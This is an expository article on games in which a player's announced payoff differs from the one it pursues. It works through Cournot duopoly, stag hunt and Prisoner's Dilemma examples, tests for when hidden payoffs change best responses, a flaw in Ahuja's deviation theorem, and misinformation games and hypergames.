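# Public versus private payoffs in games: when announced and actual objectives diverge, and what equilibria result

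## Two payoffs for one player: terms and a running example

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each party's result depends on the choices of all the parties. A textbook game usually gives each party one payoff, a number that measures how good each outcome is for it, and assumes that all parties know one another's payoffs. A smaller literature covers games in which a party has two payoffs, the one the others believe it has and the one it actually pursues. The size of the gap between the two is only one of the things that determine what the parties do and who gains or loses from the difference.

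Suppose two firms sell the same product in one market. Each announces that it wants to maximize its profit there, and each plans its output believing the other wants the same. One firm has also signed a contract, unknown to its rival, with a buyer elsewhere who pays it for every unit it produces. That firm counts both sources of income when it decides how much to produce. An outsider who judges the decision by market profit alone may well conclude that the firm plans poorly.

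*Intention Games* (Ahuja, 2017) works out one such case and suggests others. States bound by a treaty send troops to a region, and one of them then uses the deployment as a bargaining chip in talks about another treaty. A company that delivers web content for one internet provider builds a service record that helps it negotiate with other providers. In both examples, the extra reward comes from outside the game everyone is watching but depends on what happens inside it.

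The idea is older than this formal version. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, described negotiators who do better by handing a decision to an agent whose incentives differ from their own. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, gave a method for analyzing games whose players do not know one another's payoff functions. Ahuja added a public and a private payoff for each player to the definition of the game itself.

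### The terms

Osborne (2004), in *Nash Equilibrium*, defines a strategic game by its *players*, the *actions* available to each, and each player's preferences over action profiles, which are lists of one action per player. The players can be people, firms, states or animals, and each chooses once, without knowing the others' choices. A *payoff function* represents a player's preferences as numbers, with higher numbers for profiles the player prefers.

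The Prisoner's Dilemma is the standard illustration. Two suspects sit in separate cells, and each can keep quiet or inform on the other. If both keep quiet, each gets a year in prison; if both inform, each gets three. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other serves four years. Osborne assigns a payoff of 3 to going free, 2 to one year in prison, 1 to three years and 0 to four years.

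A *best response* is an action that gives a player the highest payoff against given actions of the others. Informing is a best response both to silence, where it yields 3 rather than 2, and to informing, where it yields 1 rather than 0. A *Nash equilibrium* is an action profile in which each player's action is a best response to the others' actions, so no player can gain by changing only their own. In this example, the only Nash equilibrium is for both suspects to inform, although both would prefer that both stay silent.

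Osborne splits equilibrium into two components: each player does the best it can given its beliefs about what the others will do, and those beliefs are correct. When a player's objective is hidden, players can still do the best they can given their beliefs, but it is doubtful that those beliefs are correct.

Some games have no equilibrium in which every player settles on a single action. In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins a dollar if the sides match, and the other wins it if they differ. Whatever they show, the loser would rather have shown the other side. Nash's *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games* allows *mixed strategies*, which are probability distributions over actions. In the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, each player shows heads half the time. Players who use mixed strategies compare average payoffs, weighted by probability, so the sizes of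 the payoffs matter as well as their order.

So far each player has one payoff function. Splitting it in two takes a few more terms:

- The *public payoff*, u, is the payoff function that a player has announced, or that common report gives it. Others judge its moves by u.
- The *private payoff*, v, is the function that the player actually maximises when it chooses.
- The *hidden part*, h, is the difference between them: h = v − u.
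- The *public game* is the game in which every player has its public payoff.

Each of these functions takes the whole action profile as input, so the hidden part may depend on what the other players do. The hidden part can also come from private sympathy for another player rather than from a contract. In an exercise by Osborne on the Prisoner's Dilemma, the numbers are dollar amounts, and each player values its own money plus some fraction α of the other's. If everyone assumes the players care only about their own money, then u is a player's own money and h is α times the other's.

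Ahuja requires the private payoff to be at least as large as the public one at every action profile, which suits secret rewards. Ahuja also sketches the reverse case, a "selfless game" in which a mother plays against her own interest in a game with her son and the father compensates her. The definition of h does not depend on Ahuja's requirement, so h can also be negative, which represents a hidden penalty.

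The size of h is meaningful only when u and v share a unit. Osborne points out that the payoffs 3, 2 and 1 for three outcomes describe the same preferences as 100, 0 and −2, because only the order matters in a game without randomness. Subtracting the first set from the second gives a "hidden part" of 97, −2 and −3, even though the player is hiding nothing. In the example that follows, both payoffs are in money, so they share a unit.

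### Two firms and one market

The setting is Cournot's model of competition, which dates from 1838. Osborne (2002), in *Nash Equilibrium*, a draft of a later chapter of the same textbook, gives the general form: each firm chooses how much to produce, total output determines a single market price, and a firm's profit is its revenue minus its cost. Ahuja's version has two firms, a *duopoly*, with outputs q1 and q2 between 0 and 1. The price is 1 − q1 − q2, so it falls as either firm produces more. Producing an amount q costs q²/2, which makes each further unit dearer than the last. Firm 1's public payoff is its profit in this market:

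u1 = q1(1 − q1 − q2) − q1²/2

Firm 2's is the same with the two outputs exchanged.

To find firm 1's best response, hold q2 fixed and ask what a little more output does to profit. The derivative of u1 with respect to q1 is 1 − q2 − 3q1. While this is positive, more output raises profit; once it turns negative, more output lowers it. Profit is therefore highest where the derivative is zero:

q1 = (1 − q2)/3

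If firm 2 produces nothing, firm 1 should produce 1/3. If firm 2 produces 1/2, the price is lower for any given output of firm 1, and firm 1 should cut back to 1/6.

In a Nash equilibrium firm 2 does the same calculation, so q2 = (1 − q1)/3. Putting this into firm 1's equation gives q1 = (2 + q1)/9, so 8q1 = 2 and q1 = 1/4. By symmetry q2 is also 1/4, and no other pair of outputs satisfies both equations. The price is then 1/2. Each firm takes in 1/8, spends 1/32 and keeps 3/32, or 0.09375. As a check, a firm that moved to 0.2 or 0.3 while its rival stayed at 1/4 would make only 0.09.

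Both firms could do better than this. If each produced 1/5, each would make a profit of 0.1. But a firm that expected its rival to produce 1/5 could make about 0.107 by producing 4/15, so this arrangement is not an equilibrium. Osborne shows that in many Cournot games, both firms would gain if both produced less, but neither has a reason to cut output alone. The equilibrium is therefore a benchmark for what two profit-seeking firms will do, even though it isn't the best outcome for them.

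Each firm can deduce that the other will produce exactly 1/4. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Application*, a set of course notes on imperfect competition, works through the deduction for a duopoly with the same price rule and a constant cost per unit, and the same argument applies here. Neither firm ever has a reason to produce more than 1/3, which is the best output against a rival that produces nothing. A firm that knows this about its rival will produce at least 2/9. A firm that knows its rival will produce at least 2/9 will produce at most 7/27, or about 0.259, and repeating the argument narrows the bounds to 1/4. Every step relies on knowing the rival's payoff function, however. If the rival is really maximising something else, the first step may already be wrong, and valid reasoning in the later steps will not correct the error.

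Osborne's preferred answer is that players have learned from experience with many opponents in the same role what such opponents typically do. This answer is more reliable when payoffs are hidden, because a firm that has met many rivals with secret contracts will have seen how much they actually produce, whatever it supposes their reasons to be. Experience helps less against the first rival with such a contract, or against one that has a contract only some of the time.

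Ahuja's contract does come and go. A second market, hidden from view, moves about and is in contact with at most one firm at any time. When it reaches a firm, it takes as much again as the firm supplies to the open market, covers the cost of producing it, and pays half a unit of money for each unit of the good. If firm 1 is the lucky one, its hidden part is h1 = q1/2 and its private payoff is

v1 = q1(1 − q1 − q2) − q1²/2 + q1/2

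When the hidden market is elsewhere, h1 is zero and firm 1's actual objective is the one it announced. Otherwise, at the public equilibrium output of 1/4, the bonus is 0.125, which is more than the firm's entire profit in the open market, and it gives the firm a reason to produce more than 1/4.

### Who receives which payoff

The functions u and v describe what a player announces and what it pursues, but they do not determine whether the player ends up well off. That depends on the player's *true interest*, the payoff that finally counts for the player, for its owner or for its survival. Writers who use similar mathematics treat true interest differently, so the same formula can have quite different interpretations.

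With a secret side contract, the firm receives the bonus, so its true interest is v. Suppose instead that a firm has no contract, but its accountants have misread a subsidy rule and believe that each unit of output earns an extra half unit of money. This firm also maximises v, and it produces the same amount against the same rival. But the subsidy never arrives, so its actual payoff is u. Harsanyi's account of incomplete information covers such a player, since it includes people who lack full information about "even their own payoff functions", though for simplicity his opening discussion assumes that players know their own.

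In a different case, an owner pays a hired manager partly for output, so the manager chooses with v in mind while the owner still receives the profit, u. Here rivals may know all about the arrangement, and the owner may want them to. Schelling's example is car insurance. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen who is trying to settle a claim out of court, because the other side can see that the company has a reputation to keep up for the next accident.

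Other players pretend to have a payoff that isn't theirs. Schelling observes that in ordinary bargaining each side tries to discover the other's reservation price, the worst price at which it would still make a deal, and to misrepresent its own. A seller who would accept $16,000 for a house may insist on at least $19,000. To keep up the pretence, the seller has to refuse an offer of $17,000, even though accepting it would be better than no sale. Taken alone, the refusal fits the announced payoff but not the private payoff v, under which it makes sense only as a step towards a higher offer.

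| Model | What the player acts on | What finally counts for it | What the others believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret side contract | v: market profit plus the bonus | v | That it maximises u |
| Mistaken player | v: a wrong estimate of its own payoff | u | That it maximises u, unless they have noticed the error |
| Hired manager | v: the terms of the manager's contract | u, the owner's profit | That it maximises v, if they can see the contract |
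| Player who pretends | v, pursued through moves that fit u | v | That it maximises u, if the pretence works |

A player's true interest can also differ from both u and v. A biologist, for example, may measure an animal's true interest by its surviving offspring, regardless of what the animal wants when it chooses.

The last column matters as much as the others, as another of Schelling's examples shows when compared with the secret contract. A single seller and a single buyer must agree on a price and a quantity. One of them sells a third party the right to a royalty on its own output for a lump sum. It sets the royalty so that it would lose money on every deal except the one that, without the royalty, would have given it the whole joint profit. The other side sees the contract, understands that no better offer can come, and accepts that deal. The winner's gain is the lump sum. Like Ahuja's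 contract, this one ties money to output and changes what its holder wants to do. But it works only if the other side knows about it, whereas in Ahuja's example the rival doesn't know about the contract and goes on planning for an output of 1/4.

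## Testing whether the hidden part changes any choice

Firm 2's profit depends on what firm 1 produces, not on the money firm 1 collects from its secret contract. A gap between u and v therefore affects play only if it changes a best response, so that is the first thing to check.

The check compares the player's best response under u with their best response under v for every combination of actions the other players might take. It also covers cases in which the player can only assign probabilities to those actions.

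In the duopoly, the contract adds 1/2 to the derivative of firm 1's payoff, which becomes 3/2 − q2 − 3q1. The best response rises from (1 − q2)/3 to (3/2 − q2)/3, an increase of 1/6 whatever firm 2 produces. Other contracts could be worth exactly as much to firm 1 at the public equilibrium and have no effect on its output:

| What the hidden buyer pays firm 1 | Value when both firms produce 1/4 | Firm 1's best response to q2 |
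|---|---|---|
| Half a unit of money per unit that firm 1 produces | 0.125 | (3/2 − q2)/3 |
| A flat fee | 0.125 | (1 − q2)/3 |
| Half a unit of money per unit that firm 2 produces | 0.125 | (1 − q2)/3 |
| Four thirds of firm 1's market profit or loss | 0.125 | (1 − q2)/3 |

Firm 1 cannot raise the flat fee or firm 2's output by producing more, so neither payment gives it a reason to produce more. A payment proportional to profit is largest at the output that maximizes profit, which firm 1 would have chosen anyway.

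### Hidden parts that never matter

The three harmless contracts share a form. Write a for the player's own action and s for the actions of all the others. The private payoff is then

v(a, s) = c·u(a, s) + d(s)

where c is a positive constant and d is any function of the others' actions. The flat fee and the payment for firm 2's output have c = 1, and the share of profit has c = 7/3 and d = 0. In terms of the hidden part, h = (c − 1)·u + d.

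To see why this form is harmless, take any two of the player's actions, a and b, and subtract:

v(a, s) − v(b, s) = c·[u(a, s) − u(b, s)]

The term d(s) is the same for both actions and cancels. Since c is positive, the two differences have the same sign, so u and v rank a and b in the same order.

Suppose the others use mixed strategies, or the player is unsure what they will do, so that each s has probability p(s). The expected difference under v is the sum of p(s)·c·[u(a, s) − u(b, s)] over all s. Since c is constant, this equals c times the expected difference under u, so the order of a and b is again the same.

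The player may also use a mixed strategy. Its expected payoff is the weighted average of its actions' payoffs, so it is a best response exactly when every action it uses is one. If u and v have the same pure best responses to every belief, they therefore have the same mixed best responses, and the game has the same Nash equilibria under either. Tewolde (2021) writes out the step from pure to mixed best responses in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*.

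Learning from experience makes no difference either. In fictitious play, a standard model of learning, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the average of the other's past choices. The player treats that average as a belief about what the other will do next, and *Payoff Performance of Fictitious Play* (2013) notes that two-player games related in this way produce the same learning process.

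The constant c can be below 1. If a secret partner takes nine tenths of firm 1's profit and bears nine tenths of any loss, c is 0.1 and the firm's best output is unchanged. If the partner took all the profit and bore all the loss, c would be 0 and every output would give the firm the same payoff.

### How far the converse holds

Some harmless hidden parts do not have this form. In the simplest cases, the hidden part penalizes an action the player would never choose anyway. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a secret penalty for keeping quiet while the other suspect informs does not change the player's choice, because informing was already better.

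There are also cases in which every action is sometimes best. Tewolde and Conitzer (2024), in *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best-Response Sets*, an expanded version of Tewolde's paper, discuss one that they credit to Liu. A player has three actions, and the opponent plays Left or Right:

| Action | u against Left | u against Right | v against Left | v against Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
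| Top | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Bottom | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The hidden part adds 2 to Middle's payoff or subtracts 1 from it, and leaves the payoffs of Top and Bottom unchanged. No c and d can fit this, because keeping Top and Bottom unchanged requires c = 1 and d = 0, which would leave Middle unchanged too. Even so, under both functions, Top is best when the probability of Left is at least 2/3, Middle is best when it is at most 1/3, and Bottom is best in between.

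This works because whether Middle is the best choice depends only on how it compares with Bottom. Middle's payoff minus Bottom's is −4 against Left and 2 against Right under u, and −2 and 1 under v. Halving both numbers leaves the break-even probability of Left at 1/3. The point where Top and Middle tie does move, from 1/2 under u to 5/9 under v, but Bottom gives a higher payoff than either at both probabilities.

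*Best Response Equivalence* (Morris and Ui, 2003) gives the general rule for games with finitely many actions, under a mild technical condition on the payoffs. Two payoff functions, u and v, have the same best responses to every belief if and only if the same pairs of actions tie for best at some belief and, for each such pair, the payoff difference between the two actions under v is a positive constant times the difference under u. The constant can vary from pair to pair. In Liu's example, it is 1 for Top and Bottom and 1/2 for Middle and Bottom.

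Morris and Ui show that if each pair of actions ties for best at some belief, then, again apart from special cases, the constants must all be equal, so v must be c·u + d. The converse holds for a player with only two actions, neither of which is always better, because there is only one pair to consider.

Tewolde and Conitzer prove a different kind of converse, about rules that replace each payoff with a new number depending only on the old number and its place in the table. The only such rules that preserve best responses in every game have the form c·u + d. A head office that writes one bonus formula for all its branches, without knowing what markets they face, can rely only on that form. Liu's change is safe only because of the particular numbers in that game.

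The form is also easy to check by solving a set of linear equations for c and d. Checking directly whether two games have the same best responses is harder. Tewolde and Conitzer report that Liu found a fast method for two players, and they prove that the problem is co-NP-hard with three or more, so no method is fast on all games unless P = NP. The difficulty comes from actions that may never be best. A secret penalty on such an action doesn't change the best responses, but when several opponents mix independently, it can be very hard to determine whether any combination of their strategies makes the action a best response.

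Continuous choices, such as the firms' outputs, leave more room for harmless gaps. Morris and Ui consider payoffs that, for every belief, rise to a single peak and then fall as the player's own action increases. In that case v can multiply the marginal payoff by any positive factor that depends on the player's own action. Firm 1's marginal profit is 1 − q2 − 3q1. Multiplying it by 1 + q1 gives a hidden part of

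h1 = q1²(1 − q2)/2 − q1³

h1 is not of the form (c − 1)·u + d, but firm 1's best response is still (1 − q2)/3. The derivative of h1 with respect to q1 is q1(1 − q2 − 3q1), which is zero at that output. The derivative of Ahuja's bonus is 1/2 everywhere. When u and v are smooth and single-peaked, and the best response is not at an end of the range, the test is whether the derivative of h is zero at the public best response.

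### A private payoff that is a multiple of the public one

Ahuja singles out the case v = c·u with c above 1 and observes that such a player "would never be caught". If c is 2, firm 1 makes 0.1875 at the equilibrium instead of 0.09375, but it still produces 1/4. There is no deviation to detect, because the firm does what its announced objective would have led it to do, and firm 2 earns as much as it would if there were no secret.

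The example also conflicts with Ahuja's own requirement that v is never below u. Since v is twice u, it falls below u whenever u is negative. This happens in the duopoly if, for example, firm 1 produces 0.6 and firm 2 produces 1/4. The price is then 0.15, so firm 1 takes in 0.09 and spends 0.18. Its public payoff is −0.09 and its private payoff is −0.18.

Adding a constant fixes this. Firm 1's lowest possible public payoff is −1.5, when both firms produce 1, so v = 2u + 1.5 is never below u. For other values of c, adding 1.5(c − 1) is enough. A constant is a simple case of d, so the best responses stay the same. The proof of this never uses the requirement v ≥ u, so the requirement could also be dropped.

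In practice, the list of actions may be incomplete. Suppose firm 1 could also close its plant and rent it out for 0.15. If its market profit were 0.09375, it would rent out the plant. But if a secret contract doubled its market profit and not the rent, it would stay in the market and make 0.1875. The contract doesn't affect which output firm 1 prefers, but it does affect whether firm 1 produces at all, because v is no longer the same multiple of u for every action.

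### Pure and mixed play in a stag hunt

The constant c also has to be the same for all actions of the other players. A stag hunt shows why. Two hunters each choose Stag or Hare. Stag yields 4 if the other hunter also chooses Stag and 0 if not, while Hare always yields 3. Each hunter's best response is to match the other's choice.

A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability p expects 4p from Stag and 3 from Hare. Stag is therefore a best response when p is at least 3/4.

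Suppose one hunter secretly gets an extra 1 when both hunt hare. The pure best responses stay the same, because Hare still beats Stag against Hare, by 4 instead of 3, and nothing changes against Stag. But if the other hunter hunts stag with probability p, Hare now yields 3p + 4(1 − p), or 4 − p, on average. Stag yields 4p, so it is a best response only if p is at least 4/5. A hunter who puts p at 0.77 would hunt stag under u, expecting 3.08 against 3 for hare, but would hunt hare under v, expecting 3.23 against 3.08 for stag.

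The cause is that no single c fits both payoff differences between the two actions. Stag minus Hare was 1 against Stag and −3 against Hare. The first difference is still 1, which requires c = 1, but the second is now −4, which requires c = 4/3.

Suppose instead that the hunter gets the extra 1 whenever the other player chooses Hare, whatever the hunter does. Stag then yields 4p + (1 − p) and Hare yields 4 − p, so the threshold is again 3/4. The secret bonus is as large as before, but it is now a function d of the other player's action alone.

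In a game with two players and two actions each, pure best responses depend only on the signs of these differences. Each player has two differences, one for each action of the other player, and each can be positive, negative or zero. This gives nine patterns per player, from which *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding* derives 81 types of game.

*Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) finds 15 types of game after merging those that differ only in how the players and actions are labeled. The stag hunt has the same type with and without the extra 1 at (Hare, Hare), so sorting games by sign cannot show the change in the threshold.

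Experiments with stag hunts support the theory on c but not clearly on d. *Optimization incentive and relative riskiness in experimental coordination games* compares three stag hunts that differ in their optimization premium (the gain from playing a best response rather than the other action) and their riskiness ratio (which compares the payoff ranges of the two actions). Unlike Battalio, Samuelson and van Huyck (2001), in *Optimization Incentives and Coordination Failure in Laboratory Stag Hunt Games*, the experiment raised the premium while keeping the riskiness ratio constant. This did not change how often people chose each action, which fits the scaling case, since multiplying all payoffs by c raises the premium without changing the ratio.

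However, lowering the riskiness ratio at a constant premium made people choose the risk-dominant action much more often. In the stag hunt above, that action is Hare, the better choice when the other hunter is equally likely to play Stag or Hare. A payment that depends only on the other hunter's action can change the ratio in this way. Adding 1 whenever the other plays Hare leaves the premium the same whatever a hunter believes the other will do, but it narrows the range of Stag's payoffs from 4 to 3 and widens Hare's from 0 to 1. People may respond to this change because those who dislike risk do not maximise their average winnings. For them, equal sums of money do not add equally to v, and the proof applies only to v.

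### The margin test

Often the exact form of h is unknown but there is some limit on its size, so a rougher test is useful. The test holds the other players' actions, or a belief about them, fixed. The *margin* is the highest public payoff among the player's actions minus the second highest. The *spread* is the largest value of h across those actions minus the smallest. If the margin is greater than the spread, h does not change the player's choice.

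The proof takes one line. If a is the best action under u and b is any other, then

v(a) − v(b) = [u(a) − u(b)] + [h(a) − h(b)]

The first bracket is at least the margin, and the second is at least minus the spread, so the sum is positive. An outsider who knows only that h lies between −ε and ε needs a margin above 2ε. Under Ahuja's requirement h cannot be negative, so if it is also at most ε, a margin above ε is enough. The test applies whatever the source of h, so it also covers random payoff errors within the same limits.

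Suppose firm 1 can run no machines, one or two, each producing 1/4, while firm 2 produces 1/4. Firm 1's market profit is 0, 0.09375 or 0, so one machine is best by a margin of 0.09375. A secret bonus of b per unit adds 0, b/4 or b/2, a spread of b/2. The test guarantees that firm 1 will stay with one machine if this spread is smaller than the margin, which means b is below 0.1875. Firm 1 will actually stay with one machine until b reaches 0.375, because the second machine adds only b/4 in bonus and reduces market profit by 0.09375. A bonus between 0.1875 and 0.375 therefore fails the test without changing the choice. Ahuja's bonus of 0.5 is above both figures, so firm 1 would run the second machine.

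The test doesn't work if firm 1 can choose any output, because producing slightly more than 1/4 earns almost as much as producing 1/4, so no fixed margin separates the best choice from the alternatives. We can use the derivative instead. A bonus of b per unit raises firm 1's best response by b/3, however small b is.

The margin is also zero when two actions tie. In the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, heads and tails have the same expected payoff, so a secret one-cent reward for showing heads would be enough to make a player choose it. Someone judging by u couldn't call that choice a mistake, because heads was already a best response.

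In the stag hunt with the extra 1 at (Hare, Hare), the margin at belief p is |4p − 3| and the spread is 1 − p. The test shows that the extra payment cannot change the hunter's choice when p is above 4/5 or below 2/3. Between 2/3 and 3/4, the hunter chooses Hare with or without the payment. The payment therefore changes the choice, and an observer could detect it from that choice, only when p is between 3/4 and 4/5.

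A hidden part that changes no best response at any belief never shows in behaviour, which limits what anyone can infer about objectives from choices. A firm with no secret contract, a firm with a flat fee and a firm that keeps seven thirds of its market profit all respond to a rival's output of q2 by producing (1 − q2)/3. Even with years of output records, the rival would have to see the firms' accounts to tell them apart.

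## Finding the outcome when the other players believe the announcement

Ahuja's bonus raises firm 1's best output by 1/6 whatever firm 2 produces. To find the actual output, we also need to know what firm 2 does, which depends on what it believes. In the simplest case, firm 2 believes the announcement. It thinks that both firms maximise market profit and that both know this, so it plays the public game.

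Firm 1 can predict this, because it knows what firm 2 has been told. Ahuja finds the outcome in three steps:

1. Solve the public game for its Nash equilibrium.
2. Hold all the other players at their equilibrium actions.
3. Replace the remaining player's action with its private best response to those actions.

The result is the *one-sided profile*. In the duopoly, firm 2 stays at 1/4, and firm 1's private best response is (3/2 − 1/4)/3 = 5/12.

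| | Both firms produce 1/4 | Firm 1 produces 5/12, firm 2 produces 1/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.5 | 0.33333 |
| Firm 1's market profit | 0.09375 | 0.05208 |
| Firm 1's bonus | 0.125 | 0.20833 |
| Firm 1's private payoff | 0.21875 | 0.26042 |
| Firm 2's profit | 0.09375 | 0.05208 |

Firm 1 gives up 0.04167 of market profit and collects an extra 0.08333 in bonus. Firm 2 also loses 0.04167 because the price has fallen, and gets nothing in return. The two firms' market profits are equal only by coincidence with these numbers. Firm 1 sells more, but its higher production costs exactly offset its extra revenue.

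The one-sided profile is not a Nash equilibrium, because firm 2 would have earned slightly more, 0.0567, by producing 7/36 against firm 1's output of 5/12. In Osborne's terms, both firms do the best they can given their beliefs, but only firm 1's belief is correct. Firm 2 may soon discover its mistake. It expected a price of 1/2 but sees 1/3, and since it knows its own output, it can work out that firm 1 produced 5/12. The profile is therefore a prediction for a single round, or for the first round after the contract reaches firm 1.

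If the public game has several equilibria, the procedure gives a separate answer for each. In the stag hunt, suppose one hunter secretly gets an extra 2 for every hare. If both hunters expected to hunt stag, this hunter switches to Hare, which is now worth 5 to them compared with 4 for a shared stag, and the other gets nothing. If both expected to hunt hare, both still do. To choose between these predictions, we need to know which equilibrium the players expected as well as u and v.

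### A test for deviations, and a gap in its proof

Outsiders see only u, so they need a way to recognise a deviation without knowing v. Ahuja calls a profile *publicly deviant* for a player if the player had some other action b that satisfies

v(a, s) ≥ u(b, s) > u(a, s)

where a is what the player did and s is what the others did. The second inequality means that the player has public regret, since b would have given it more public payoff. The first means that its private payoff was at least as high as the public payoff it passed up. Ahuja calls b a witness of the deviation. In the duopoly, 1/4 is a witness against firm 1's output of 5/12, because 0.26042 ≥ 0.09375 > 0.05208.

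In Ahuja's Theorem 1, one player plays its private best response while the others keep to a public equilibrium. By the theorem, the resulting profile is publicly deviant for that player exactly when it is not an equilibrium of the public game.

One direction is immediate. If a witness b exists, then a is not a best response under u, so the profile cannot be a public equilibrium.

For the other direction, suppose the profile is not a public equilibrium. Ahuja infers that a is not a best response under u, so some action b has u(b, s) > u(a, s). Since a is a best response under v, v(a, s) ≥ v(b, s). Ahuja also requires v to be at least as large as u everywhere, so v(b, s) ≥ u(b, s). Therefore v(a, s) ≥ u(b, s), and b is a witness.

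The first inference is mistaken because a profile can also fail to be an equilibrium when one of the other players is not making a best response. Ahuja dismisses this possibility because only one player's payoff differs between the public game and that player's own view of it. But the others chose their actions as responses to that player's public equilibrium action, and that player has since switched to a different one.

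A small game shows that this can happen. Player 1 chooses T or B, player 2 chooses L or R, and each cell gives player 1's public payoff first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

Player 1 gets 1 in every cell, so it is indifferent between T and B. Player 2 prefers L against T and R against B. One public equilibrium is (T, L).

If player 1 now receives a hidden reward of 1 at (B, L), player 1's private best response to L becomes B, and the one-sided profile is (B, L). This is not a public equilibrium, because player 2 would rather have played R. By the theorem, it should be publicly deviant for player 1. But T and B both give player 1 a public payoff of 1 against L, so there is no public regret and no witness.

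Player 2 is the one with public regret, despite having no secret objective. An observer who sees that (B, L) is not an equilibrium and looks for the player who could have done better will wrongly accuse player 2.

Even without the hidden reward, the tie leaves B among player 1's best responses to L, so Ahuja's procedure allows (B, L) as an outcome although v and u are identical. A private payoff of c·u also leaves the player's best responses unchanged, but for the same reason the one-sided profile may not be a public equilibrium.

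The theorem holds if the player's public best response to the others' equilibrium actions is unique. If the private best response is that same action, the profile is the public equilibrium and there is no regret. Any other action yields strictly less public payoff, so there is regret and the profile is not a public equilibrium. The duopoly meets the uniqueness condition because each firm's market profit has a single peak for any output of its rival. When ties are possible, Ahuja's argument still proves the narrower claim that the profile is publicly deviant exactly when the player's own action is not a public best response.

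The first inequality in the definition could also be dropped. Suppose firm 1's contract paid the same bonus per unit but charged a flat fee of 1. The firm would still produce 5/12 and its rival would still lose 0.04167, but firm 1's private payoff would be about −0.74, so the profile would no longer count as publicly deviant. Using public regret alone, the profile would be classified the same way with or without the fee, and an outsider can calculate public regret from u.

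### Honest players sometimes gain

Ahuja draws the corollary that when a player with a secret deviates, the outcome is "suboptimal" for every honest player, because it is not an equilibrium of the public game. This claim holds in the duopoly but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In the public equilibrium of that game, both suspects inform and each gets a payoff of 1. Suppose an accomplice outside has secretly promised the first suspect a reward worth 2 for keeping quiet. If the second suspect informs, the first suspect now gets 2 from keeping quiet and 1 from informing, so the first suspect keeps quiet. The resulting profile is publicly deviant, with informing as the witness. The second suspect, who has no secret and believes the announcement, still informs and goes free, which raises the second suspect's payoff from 1 to 3, the highest in the game.

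The corollary also fails if "suboptimal" means that the honest player could have chosen better given what the other actually did, since informing is still the second suspect's best response to silence. An equilibrium only means that no player can gain by changing their own action alone, and in this game it gives the lowest total payoff of any outcome. The reasoning behind the corollary mistakenly treats an equilibrium as good for the players.

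Even in the duopoly the effect depends on the contract. With firm 2 at 1/4, its profit is

0.09375 − (q1 − 1/4)/4

so firm 2 loses when the secret makes firm 1 expand and gains when the secret makes it contract. Suppose a hidden partner pays firm 1 a quarter of a unit of money for each unit of output below 1 that it leaves unproduced. This payment is never negative, so it meets Ahuja's requirement. Firm 1 cuts its output to 1/6, the price rises to 7/12, and firm 2's profit rises to 0.11458. What matters to an honest player is the direction in which the secret moves the other's action, and whether the honest player benefits from a move in that direction.

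### Two secrets at once

Ahuja leaves games with several deviating players to future work, but the procedure extends easily to them if every player believes the others' announcements. Each player with a secret objective then plays its best response, under that objective, to the others' equilibrium actions in the announced game.

Suppose both firms have the bonus contract and each believes that the other has none. Each expects its rival to produce 1/4, so each produces 5/12. The price falls to 1/6, and each firm loses 0.01736 in the open market. Each also receives a bonus of 0.20833, so its private payoff is 0.19097.

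Each firm had expected 0.26042. Had both stayed at 1/4, they would have collected the bonus on a smaller output and made 0.21875 each. The secret contracts have put the firms in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, though neither knows it. Both are worse off, by their own private standards, than if both had behaved as announced, but a firm that kept to the announcement alone would make only 0.17708 by producing 1/4 against a rival at 5/12.

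### When each player solves a different game

In the case of two secrets, each firm has a wrong picture of the game. *Noisy Games* (Varsos, Flouris and Bitsaki, 2023) studies such situations as *misinformation games*. A misinformation game consists of the actual game and, for each player, the game that player thinks it is playing. Each player finds a Nash equilibrium of its own version and plays its part in it. The paper calls the resulting combination of strategies a *natural misinformed equilibrium*. The actual game determines the payoffs.

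This resembles Ahuja's procedure but gives a different answer for the duopoly. If firm 2's version is the public game, firm 2 produces 1/4 as before. In firm 1's version, firm 1 has the bonus and firm 2 maximises market profit. In that game's equilibrium, firm 1 produces 7/16 and firm 2 produces 3/16, because a rival that knew about the bonus would cut its output in response to firm 1's extra output. Firm 1 therefore produces 7/16, expecting firm 2 to cut its output to 3/16, but firm 2 still produces 1/4.

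The difference lies in what firm 1 believes about firm 2's beliefs. Ahuja's firm knows that its rival is unaware of its actual objective, so it responds to 1/4. A firm in a misinformation game assumes that its rival sees the same game as it does. This error lowers firm 1's private payoff only slightly, from 0.26042 to 0.25977, but reduces firm 2's profit further, to 0.04688.

Ahuja's assumption is more plausible for a holder of a secret contract. The misinformation model suits a firm whose accountants have misread a subsidy rule. That firm may well suppose that its rival has also heard of the subsidy. It produces 7/16 and expects a payoff of 0.287. Since the subsidy doesn't exist, the firm receives 0.041, less than half of what it would have made by producing 1/4.

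In 1977 Bennett introduced *hypergames*, which give each player its own version of the game. *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) explains that players in a hypergame may disagree about who is playing, which actions are available and what everyone prefers. A standard example is the fall of France in 1940. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) describes the French High Command as seeing two options, to reinforce the Maginot line or the north. The main German attack came through the Ardennes, between them. Such a surprise can happen even when neither side hides its payoffs, because one side's version of the game leaves out an available action.

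Hypergame theory also classifies games by whether players realise that the others may see a different game. In a *first-level* hypergame, no player does, and firm 1 produces 7/16. In a *second-level* hypergame, at least one player does, and firm 1 produces 5/12 if it has understood firm 2's view correctly.

The usual solution concept for hypergames is less useful here. As Trencsenyi and colleagues define it, a *hypergame Nash equilibrium* of a first-level hypergame must be a Nash equilibrium in every player's own version of the game. The duopoly has none, because the only equilibrium is (1/4, 1/4) in firm 2's version and (7/16, 3/16) in firm 1's. The concept selects outcomes that would surprise no player, whereas a believed announcement normally leads to a surprise. A natural misinformed equilibrium, by contrast, always exists in a finite game, because each player's version has at least one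 Nash equilibrium.

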